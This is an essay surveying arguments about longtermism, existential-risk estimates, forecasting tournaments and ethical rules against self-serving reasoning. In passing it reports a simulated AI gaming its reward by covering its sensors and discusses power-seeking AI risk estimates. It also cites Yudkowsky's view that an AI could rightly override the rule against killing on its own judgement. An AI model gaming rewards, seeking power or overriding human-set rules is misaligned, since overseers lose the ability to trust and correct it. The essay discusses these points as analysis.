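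The cautious person's position is even odder if the uncertainty can be resolved. Suppose it is about the ancient Indus Valley, and years of digging would settle it. The cautious person knows that whatever the archaeologists discover, they will end up thinking the risky option no better than the safe one, yet until someone digs, they must judge the risky option better.

These are real problems for anyone who adds up all value on a single scale with no upper limit. Wilkinson says that similar problems arise for several other theories of value, though he concedes that they are less severe for at least one. But he defends only a claim about which option is better when the probabilities are given. A fanatic who wants to act on that claim must still judge which of many tiny probabilities is largest, and nobody can tell one in 10²⁰ from one in 10²⁵. Even a child saved by a bednet has some tiny chance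 of growing up to prevent human extinction. So even if fanaticism is true, it may be almost no help in deciding what to do, or people may be able to use it to justify whatever they like by choosing the probabilities.

### Why a dangerous future is worth less

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad grants longtermists fanaticism, total utilitarianism and expected value, but argues that they have misjudged how long the future is likely to be. Many of them believe both that extinction is a serious danger and that preventing it is astronomically valuable. In Thorstad's model, the danger doesn't add to the value of preventing it.

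Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and *r* the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If we count a century only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century and each century is worth v, the expected value of the whole future is 0.8v/0.2, or 4v. That is the value of only four centuries, because at that level of risk humanity probably won't last long.

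Now suppose we can halve the risk for this century only, from 20% to 10%. If humanity survives the century, it gets that century's value, v, plus a future worth 4v, for a total of 5v. Cutting the risk raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, so the expected value rises from 4v to 4.5v, a gain of half a century's worth of value.

The starting risk makes no difference to this result. Surviving the century is always worth v/r, and cutting the risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by f × r. Multiplying the two gives

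f × r × v/r = f × v

At a starting risk of 2%, survival is worth 50v, ten times as much as before, but halving this century's risk adds only one percentage point to the chance of survival, so the gain is again 0.5v. Even removing that risk completely would add no more than v.

Bostrom valued a one in 100 million reduction in extinction risk at 100 million lives. With his figure of a billion people per century and a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five billion lives, and the same reduction is worth 50 lives.

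Part of the explanation is a mistake that Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls focusing on cumulative risk instead of period risk. Bostrom's calculation depends on reducing the cumulative risk that humanity will fail to survive for a billion years. If the risk per century were constant, it would have to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Preventing one catastrophe this century does very little to improve that chance if another is likely to follow.

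Longtermists can answer that later centuries will be better than this one, with more people living happier lives. Thorstad allows for this. The table shows the gain from halving the risk under several assumptions, calculated from his formulas.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century is equally valuable | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 2.5v | 250v |
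| Value grows with the square of time | 22.5v | about 250,000v |
| Equal centuries, but the risk halves in all of them | 5v | 500v |

The gains become astronomical only when growth is fast and the risk is already low, so people who believe that humanity is in great danger can't use the figures in the right-hand column.

Still, half a century of everybody's life is a great deal. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be very valuable, and bednets aren't automatically the better use of the money under the model. If a century holds 10 billion lives and the total risk is 20%, Greaves and MacAskill's cut of one in 100,000 for $1 billion is worth 500,000 lives, or one for every $2,000. This is about twice as good as bednets, provided we count unborn lives the same as saved ones. The quality of the guess about what the billion dollars would achieve had seemed unimportant when the advantage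 was trillions to one, but an advantage of two to one depends completely on that guess.

### If the danger passes

The model assumes that the risk never changes. Many longtermists believe instead that humanity is going through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. In their view, we have become powerful enough to destroy ourselves before learning how to avoid it, but we will be fairly safe if we get through the next few centuries.

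Suppose that the risk is 20% in this century and the next, then falls permanently to 0.1% per century. Reaching the safe period is worth 999v. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by ten percentage points. Because the next century still carries a 20% risk, the chance of reaching safety rises by eight points. Eight per cent of 999v is about 80v, so the same action is 160 times as valuable as under constant risk. If the later risk is only 0.01%, the gain is about 800v.

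The dangerous period has to be short, though. The 80v falls to about 14v if the period lasts ten centuries, and back to 0.5v if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should do almost anything to survive the weekend, but the second will die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

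Sagan and Ord hope the risk will fall so far and so fast because humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad thinks this explanation lacks detail, and doubts that familiar trends such as better institutions could cut the risk hundreds of times over. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments available, but objects that consumption drives the danger in the model, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. He also objects that countries tend to leave the cost of protecting the world to each other. Others hope that settling space will reduce the risk. That would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but a colony on Mars wouldn't obviously stop a hostile superintelligence, and Ord puts all natural risks together at one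 in 10,000 this century, out of a total risk of one in six.

Thorstad leaves the argument that matters most to people worried about AI to a footnote. A very capable AI system might end the time of perils by managing every other risk, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity. He says that this raises too many questions to settle in one paper, which is reasonable. But many people who fear AI also expect it to bring lasting safety if it goes well, so his conclusion doesn't yet apply to them. The single controller that might provide this safety is also very close to what critics such as Torres and Sankar fear.

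Even someone who gives the two-century story only a one in ten chance of being true, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value halving this century's risk at about 8.5v. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about the level of risk. Economists have used 0.1% a year as an estimate of extinction risk, but Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both estimates equally credible should end up much closer to Ng's, because most of the expected future comes from the possibility that he is right. The reply also quotes Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give humanity a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

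This is a strong answer, and a credence of one in ten is far too high to count as a Pascal's mugging. Thorstad has shown that the astronomical estimates depend on a forecast about how safe the world will be centuries from now, but not that this forecast is unlikely enough to ignore.

### The optimizer's curse

Even an unbiased forecaster can go wrong by choosing the option that looks best out of many. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision-making, named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

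Imagine three charities that would each save 10 lives with a certain grant. An analyst's estimates are unbiased but rough, and each is equally likely to be 5 or 15. The analyst recommends the charity with the highest estimate. That estimate will be 15 unless all three are 5, which happens one time in eight, so it averages 13.75 even though the charity saves only 10 lives. Adding charities makes an overestimate more likely, and adding ones with rougher estimates makes it larger. A search through every way of helping the world will therefore tend to pick projects that someone has badly overestimated.

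The usual remedy is to treat a new estimate as evidence to combine with what we already knew. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in 2011, when he was running GiveWell. Suppose that charities typically save about 10 lives per grant, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5. A careful trial of one charity gives an estimate of 20, with an error of about 5. If both follow a bell curve, the weight to put on the new estimate is

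5² / (5² + 5²) = ½

and the corrected figure is halfway between 10 and 20, at 15. A rough calculation about another charity gives 1,000, with an error of about 500. Its weight is 5² / (5² + 500²), or about one in 10,000, so the corrected figure is 10.1. The charity that looked fifty times better is now worse.

This is only a partial answer to longtermism, because the result depends mostly on the bell curve, which makes a charity that saves 1,000 lives practically impossible before anybody looks at the evidence. Some projects really have been thousands of times better than the average one, as the campaign to eradicate smallpox surely was. Someone who allows for a few such projects will reduce the estimate of 1,000 by much less. The curse is a good reason to distrust the top of a list, including a list of bednet charities, but it doesn't determine how large the correction should be. On Greaves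 and MacAskill's smallest population figure, AI safety beats bednets by a factor of 4,000, and a correction that big is easy to believe when the key input is a guess.

### Probabilities without measurements

The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani thinks no correction will help, because some of these numbers shouldn't exist. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, part of an exchange of letters, he argues that probability is powerful when it summarises data, but that effective altruists habitually replace missing data with their own beliefs and calculate as before. If they say they rely on experts, he asks why they don't consult theologians who study the end of the world.

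Masrani also thinks that forecasting humanity's future is impossible in principle. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that the course of history depends heavily on what people will discover, and that we can't predict it because we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. He applies this argument to probabilities too, including Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, but he allows conditional predictions of the form "if this happens, that will follow".

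Masrani's correspondent, Mauricio, gave the usual rationalist reply that anyone who acts under uncertainty relies on such beliefs anyway. Masrani answers that choosing the probabilities is itself a decision, so a person who made every decision by expected value would never get started. That is true, but it only shows that people must begin with some judgements they haven't calculated.

The argument from Popper goes too far. Nobody in 2022 knew which discoveries would improve AI, yet forecasters gave probabilities for how well it would do on particular tests, and other people could later check those probabilities against the results. Masrani asks what a credence about the distant future could correlate with. A forecast about next year can be compared with what happens that year. His complaint is much harder to answer for a forecast about 2100, because nobody can check it in time for the result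 to be useful.

When there is no data, a probability estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote down each step of his 2021 estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it will be possible to build AI systems capable and independent enough to be dangerous, 80% that people will have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe systems will be much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones, and 65% that some of the unsafe ones will seek power in very damaging ways. Multiplying these gives about 14%. Two further steps, that this damage leads to the loss of all human control and that this loss is an existential catastrophe, lowered his estimate to 5%.

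*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the reasoning behind the 40% and 65% estimates. Much of that reasoning relies on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad replies that an agent may find something useful without pursuing it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. To argue that AI will cause a catastrophe, one must show that AI systems will care so little about humans that they would disempower all of us.

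He accepts that training can go wrong. One simulated system, which earned rewards when it could see no dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such examples come from simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why. A chatbot's answer to an ethics question is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave after training that rewarded something else, and GPT-4o is now an old model. He makes a better logical point about Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of its steps. Halving the 40% therefore halves the final answer, and no measurement shows which figure to use.

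### Cluelessness about distant effects

A different doubt, which applies to bednets as much as to AI safety, is that almost any act may have enormous effects that nobody could foresee. Nearly everything we do changes who meets whom and when they have children. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman gave the example of a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman out of pity, not knowing that Hitler will be one of her distant descendants.

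Greaves answered part of this in 2016. The bandit had no reason to think that sparing the woman was more likely than killing her to lead to the birth of a very bad person, or a very good one. When we have no evidence either way, the possibilities cancel out and we can go by the effects we can foresee. The hard cases are those where we have reasons on both sides and can't tell which are stronger. For example, saving children from malaria may affect population growth, politics and the economy for generations, in some ways for better and in others for worse.

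Projects meant to protect the future have the same problem. Thorstad notes that Ord and others think research into systems for pushing asteroids away from the Earth would be a bad idea, because the same technology could push an asteroid towards us. Large asteroids rarely hit the Earth by themselves, so the defence might be more dangerous than the threat. It is therefore unclear whether such a system would reduce or increase the risk of extinction, and multiplying the effect by 10¹⁶ lives makes that uncertainty more alarming.

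Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that if we take this uncertainty seriously, we may be unable to say that a good malaria charity is better than one that grants wishes to sick children. Few sceptics of longtermism would welcome that conclusion. They could avoid it by ignoring effects they can't predict, but they would need a reason why those effects don't matter. Longtermists need a reason to think they can predict some of them. Their best example may be the effect of preventing extinction, because a world with people and a world without them will still differ in a million years, though whether the world with people is better depends on how they will live.

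### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Since so much depends on credences, it matters how well people form them. The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The others were experts, mostly in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease.

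The participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so on those questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and, for AI, from a post the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar.

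| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters' figures support the view that longtermists exaggerate. Ord's 10% estimate for AI is more than 25 times their 0.38%, although he was estimating something broader over a slightly longer period. The experts may also have been an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and just over half of the experts who started dropped out.

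But 0.38% is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. With 8 billion people alive, it comes to about 30 million expected deaths, not counting future people. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Someone who trusts the superforecasters completely can still think that the world spends too little on AI safety.

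The discussions themselves give more support to sceptics of the whole exercise. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's mind. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more when there was less risk of embarrassing feedback. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Some participants instead blamed dull comment threads and a lack of time. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Well-informed people's estimates can therefore differ by a factor of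 more than 150, which lets a donor get almost any answer by choosing whom to believe.

Estimates also depend on the form of the question. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought tournament participants would be less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested that.

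### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

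This supports the people who warned that AI was coming quickly and weakens the case for relying on the superforecasters' calm about it, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology and expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat the public but didn't beat simple predictions that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters were. Most importantly, the institute found no relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose forecasts about 2100 to trust.

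AI forecasts have become bolder since then. The AI Futures Project, a group best known for the scenario "AI 2027", regularly estimates when AI will reach certain milestones. One milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. In the summer the group moved its dates slightly earlier again, and said that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them.

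These revisions may be a proper response to surprising evidence, since AI has kept beating expectations. Both updates moved the dates in the same direction, although two moves are too few to establish a pattern. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, so a long run of such moves would suggest that the forecasters were adjusting too slowly, an error on the side of caution. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, and both figures now look very low.

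None of this shows what such systems will do. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% for extinction from AI alone to 1% for extinction from any cause, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Faster progress therefore gives both groups a reason to worry more, but the experts' estimate is still six times the superforecasters' even when both assume that the technology arrives.

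## Insiders' warnings: good aims in the hands of self-deceiving people

Mistaken estimates do more damage when the errors tend to fall in one direction. Some rationalists and effective altruists worry that people tend to err in their own favour without noticing. They advise pursuing good aims through fixed rules, ordinary decency and other people's consent, even when a direct calculation favours something else.

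### Corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He starts with revolutionaries who believe they are morally better than the rulers they overthrow, and then become corrupt themselves. They need not have planned this. If ancestors who behaved this way gained power and had more children, people today may have inherited both a sincere belief that they want power for everyone's sake and impulses to use it for themselves once they have it. As the Alignment Forum's entry on *ethical injunction* explains, the sincerity helps them gain power because people won't give it to someone who looks corrupt, and the simplest way to look honest is to believe that you are.

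Feeling that you should take power for the common good is poor evidence that you should. Suppose a coup would help in 10 of every 1,000 cases where someone considers one. The plotters recognise 9 of those 10, but they also wrongly think a coup would help in a tenth of the other 990 cases, or 99. A coup therefore seems right in 108 cases but would help in only 9 of them, or one in twelve. The feeling raises the chance that a coup would help from 1% to about 8%, but people who act on it will usually do harm.

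The plotters can't correct for this just by looking harder, because a distorted judgement feels like seeing the facts. Yudkowsky's remedy is to adopt rules in advance, such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He thought it would be a mistake to forbid only what *seems* to benefit the tribe, because people would reply that their own plan really would benefit it.

Philosophers often test such rules with a runaway train that will kill five people unless you push one person in front of it. Yudkowsky suggests replying that no human can be as certain of the facts as the story requires, but he admits that this looks like a dodge, since life sometimes does force such choices on us. To catch the guilty, for example, every legal system accepts that some innocent people will go to prison. He keeps the rule against killing because people who let the end justify the means get awful results,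 not because he thinks the rule is right in itself, and he calls this position "reflective consequentialism". He thought an AI without the human weakness for power could rightly push the one person if there were really no alternative. He wrote that before developers began training AI systems on huge amounts of human writing, including many people's excuses for their own conduct.

The argument depends on whether people's errors tend to favor themselves. Yudkowsky acknowledges that creatures who exaggerated the harm of benefiting themselves would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. He offers an evolutionary story and an appeal to history, but no figures for how often people err or by how much. The evolutionary story is believable for people who want power or money, but it fits less well when someone expects to go to prison for the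 cause, unless we count admiration as a reward.

The argument is also harder to defend when the stakes are large. If a justified coup does more than eleven times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the 9 successes outweigh the 99 failures. Yudkowsky can answer that the plotters' estimate of the benefit comes from the same untrustworthy minds. Even if longtermists are right about the size of the future, they would still have to trust their own judgement that the coup would protect it.

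### Rules against your own cleverness

An ethical injunction, in Yudkowsky's terms, is a rule not to do something even when it is the right thing to do. Such a rule can make sense because people only ever know what their own brains have judged to be right, which can be wrong. The example in the Alignment Forum's entry is a rule against robbing a bank, even to give the money to a good cause.

Self-serving bias is one reason to have such rules. Another, Yudkowsky thinks, is that some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong in ways their planners never considered. Someone who lies to win support for a good cause may get away with it for years, but has to keep protecting the lie from every fact that might expose it, and a single discovery can undo all the good it did. He compares this to a lottery, in which some ticket wins but nobody has good reason to buy one, because nobody knows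 which ticket will win.

LessWrong's entry on *ethical injunction* gives a reason to follow such injunctions that would apply even to someone with perfect judgement. A priest who hears a murder plan in confession could save a life by going to the police. But people planning murders confess only if they expect priests to keep quiet, so if priests reported these plans, they would soon stop hearing them.

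A clever reader will want to redo the calculation with all these dangers included, and then rob the bank if robbery still comes out ahead. Yudkowsky replied that the same brain would be doing the new calculation. He had noticed that people who think they are smarter than their ethics always argue for looser rules, whereas we would expect an honest search for the truth to sometimes favor stricter ones. He also warned against putting off the decision about whether a rule applies until you are tempted to break it.

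Yudkowsky did not make the rules absolute, and one of his examples shows why. During the Second World War, the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid and three companions boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman discovered them, believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him, decided it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky's model injunction is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, yet he couldn't bring himself to criticise Haukelid, even though Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway.

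If the rule can give way here, it is a very strong presumption rather than a prohibition, and someone has to judge which other cases are like the ferry. Haukelid was fighting a war and knew exactly what was on the boat, whereas someone who kills to prevent a disaster fifty years away has only a forecast.

### Karnofsky on maximising

Yudkowsky's revolutionaries set out to do good and end up serving themselves, whereas Karnofsky worried about people who keep trying to do good, but too single-mindedly. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), he pointed out that maximising one thing means sacrificing everything else for it whenever they conflict, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, which none of them can define precisely or measure reliably. Some think a long-run future with more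 people is better, while others, who care most about preventing suffering, think nearly the opposite.

Karnofsky imagined what would happen if they all followed the idea without reservations. People with opposite views about the future would treat each other as enemies. Members would be bad friends, unwilling to inconvenience themselves to help someone in need. Many would also be dishonest, since it is unclear whether a utilitarian should keep a promise when breaking it would do more good. Even if 80% of the movement's utilitarians decided in favour of honesty, he argued, the other 20% would be enough to make deception widespread, and honesty might then become a worse policy for the rest.

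He thought effective altruists mostly avoid all this, but he credited their good sense rather than their ideas. Most of them take a job at an organisation with unusual goals and ordinary methods, give an unusual amount to charity, perhaps become vegans, and otherwise live much as they would have anyway. He called this fragile for a growing movement, because the ideas themselves include no limit on how far to take them, and he had seen some members showing off how extreme they were willing to be. He reassessed this after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November.

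One objection is that if honesty and friendship help people do good, a competent maximiser will be an honest friend, so the fault lies in maximising badly. Karnofsky replied that honesty is also good in itself, and that he would be uncomfortable with an argument against it even if the reasoning seemed sound. He added that spreading a goal can work against it, since "do the most good" might be the correct aim and still lead many of the people who hear it to do harm.

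One commenter thought this warning had the danger backwards, because the stronger pressure on effective altruists is towards moderation. Like everyone else, the commenter argued, they want to be liked, to have a normal life and to avoid embarrassing each other by seeming weird, so they need reminding why maximising matters. This may well be true of most of them, but in a movement with 10,000 moderate members and five reckless ones, the five can still do a lot of harm.

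Effective altruists can also keep the idea of maximising but limit its scope. MacAskill defines effective altruism in terms of doing the most good "with a given unit of resources", so someone can give away a tenth of their income as effectively as possible and spend the rest on themselves. This limit relieves much of the pressure on friendships and private life, but it doesn't settle what people may do to get the resources.

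### The unilateralist's curse

A group can go wrong even if all its members are moderate, honest and unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and each decides alone. Suppose that several scientists know how to make a virus more contagious, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each has a 5% chance of misjudging this and publishing. If they judge independently, the chance that all *n* of them get it right is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is

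1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Number of scientists | Chance that someone publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

None of these scientists is selfish or has a general bias towards publishing. The harm happens because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Similarly, an analyst who funds the charity with the highest estimate tends to fund an overestimated one. Many people could have released wild rabbits in mid-nineteenth-century Australia. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin decided that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

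Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. They could share their information, or leave the decision to a law or a vote. If they can't communicate, each could demand a larger benefit before acting. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if the estimated benefit is larger than the typical error in such estimates. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting.

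Voting works especially well if people make their mistakes independently. If five scientists each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 23%, but the chance that at least three are is only about 0.12%. But people who read the same blogs and talk to the same friends may well make the same mistakes, and voting protects a community least when its members think alike. If all five scientists would be wrong together, the chance that someone publishes is 5% whether or not they vote.

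Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judging by the past, it is not at all clear that conformity would have made the world better, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most of the colleagues who could have leaked them presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember the successful mavericks and forget the failures, and that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included outsiders, many of whom would have supported him. But other people who want to act alone could defend themselves the same way, by imagining whichever voters would agree with them.

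### "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked at leading centres for research on existential risk, Cremer in Oxford and Kemp in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they warned that their field's methods might even increase the danger of harm. They wanted real voters to have a say in decisions about these risks.

The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* describes the field's dominant approach as a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Few people hold any of these views, and in one survey fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified even with consequentialism in general. Cremer and Kemp object that a small group with an unusual idea of what counts as a catastrophe is advising governments about risks that everyone would bear. They don't claim that an unpopular view must be false.

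Cremer and Kemp are particularly worried about harm from the measures people take to prevent a disaster. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to respond to emergencies by taking new powers and hiding how they use them. The threat of sudden nuclear war, for example, led the United States to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and seventy million people would be dead in twenty-five minutes. Governments could claim even greater powers if they feared human extinction.

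Cremer and Kemp therefore want people from more varied backgrounds to study these risks, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to debate and approve the policies researchers recommend. They cite work showing that a varied group can solve problems more accurately than a uniform one, even if its members are individually less accurate. They also think citizens would almost never agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia, partly because they could be among those sacrificed.

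Citizens' assemblies could help prevent everyone from thinking alike, but the record of democracies in emergencies is not reassuring, and several of Cremer and Kemp's own examples come from a democracy. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Cremer and Kemp could reply that frightened legislators differ greatly from citizens who have time to deliberate, but governments rarely think they have that time in an emergency.

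On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic said that the paper covered too much and often asserted claims without arguing for them. The critic also pointed out that it never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. For longtermists this is a serious gap, because the people with the most at stake can't vote. *Technocracy vs populism* concludes that decisions have lower expected value, on average, when they are more populist.

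In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described what happened before she and Kemp published their paper. It went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Many of the effective altruists who read it were generous and helpful. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop it, largely because they feared it would offend the field's funders. Cremer didn't know whether the fear was justified, but said she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper.

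The funders responded quickly and well. MacAskill offered to help pay for more such criticism, and another grantmaker said the paper wouldn't count against its authors or their institutions. These promises are good evidence about the funders' intentions, but they don't show that scholars in the field were free to criticise it. Scholars who expect punishment may keep quiet even if nobody plans to punish them. Several people privately thanked the authors for writing what they wouldn't have dared to write themselves.

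### Getting off the train to Crazy Town

Many effective altruists have a simpler defence, which they follow more often than they write down. If an argument leads to a conclusion that is both speculative and fanatical, they take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. A speculative conclusion rests on a lot of theory and very little observation. They use "fanatical" more loosely than philosophers do, to mean putting all of a movement's resources into one project that will probably fail.

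Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worked at Open Philanthropy, called the route to such conclusions "the train to Crazy Town". Someone might start with malaria nets, then move to preventing engineered pandemics because future people matter too. Next they learn that the universe may be infinite, and that under some decision theories their choices could matter to infinitely many beings they can never reach. If they keep multiplying probabilities by the number of beings affected, those beings outweigh everything else they care about. Almost everyone gets off the train before this point, but it is unclear whether they have a good reason to stop where they do.

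People who refuse to follow an argument to an absurd conclusion have part of a justification. An argument with ten steps, each 90% likely to be right, has only about a 35% chance of being right throughout, and mistakes are harder to find when nobody can test the conclusion. But 35% of an infinite benefit is still infinite, so this discount doesn't give them a reason to refuse. The hope of better evidence doesn't either, because most people would refuse even if they knew that none would ever turn up. They seem to reject the conclusion because it is absurd and look for a reason afterwards. Wilkinson showed that any general theory that rejects fanaticism has strange consequences of its own, so the norm of rejecting absurd conclusions looks ad hoc as an account of which option is best.

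Rejecting an argument because its conclusion seems absurd is easier to defend as advice for people who make mistakes. An accountant who finds that a corner shop made a profit of a billion dollars will look for a misplaced decimal point, even before she knows which figure is wrong, because she knows roughly what corner shops earn. Effective altruists have no such independent knowledge of the best way to help the world, and their sense of the absurd may only reflect what their friends find normal. In 2008 most people would have found it absurd to spend a career worrying about AI, and those who rejected the idea for that reason missed something important.

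Effective altruists could make the norm more principled by deciding beforehand which features of an argument should reduce their trust in it, and applying the same test to conclusions they like. Someone who rejects calculations that multiply by an infinite universe, but accepts one that multiplies by 10²⁴ future people without hard evidence about the project, should be able to explain the difference.

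### Noticing when the warning applies

All this advice relies on the person whose judgement is in doubt. Someone who can deceive himself into thinking a fraud will help the world can also deceive himself into thinking it isn't a fraud. Bostrom and colleagues admit that people can resist the unilateralist's curse only if they first realise they face it.

Self-deception weakens some rules more than others. It is hard to kill someone without realizing it, so a rule against killing will usually come to mind when it matters. A rule against cheating to seize power is easier to get around, because a founder who pushes out the board may sincerely believe they are rescuing the organization. Karnofsky's advice to be moderate is weaker still. People judge what is moderate by looking at their friends, so in a group where everyone takes enormous risks, large ones will seem moderate. And people who find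 an argument convincing may not think of it as speculative.

People can also use the warnings to excuse doing nothing. An engineer who discovers that her company is hiding a dangerous fault could tell herself that she only wants to be a hero, and that her colleagues know about the fault too and have all decided to keep quiet. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's warnings would both seem to support her silence, which would also save her job. But if people err in their own favour, she should be suspicious of her reasons for staying silent as well. Similarly, a donor may dismiss an argument as fanatical mainly because following it would be expensive.

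Yudkowsky's advice to settle the rules before the temptation arises helps with both kinds of excuse, especially if someone else can enforce them. A charity that requires two signatures on every large payment doesn't depend on its director recognising his own bad faith. Cremer's proposals for effective altruism included protection for whistleblowers and open decisions about funding, which could restrain even people who see no need for restraint. Such checks work only if the people doing the checking can safely say no. The scholars who tried to stop Cremer and Kemp from publishing thought they couldn't, because they depended on the same few funders.

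## The defence: refusing to calculate leaves larger blind spots

People can easily call an argument fanatical when acting on it would cost them money, and defenders of calculation think people wrongly do this all the time without noticing. Someone who refuses to compare helping a sick child abroad with funding a local theatre still has to decide where their money goes, and will usually give it to whatever feels closest. Defenders see calculation as a way to find the victims people overlook when they rely on ordinary feeling.

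### Scope neglect

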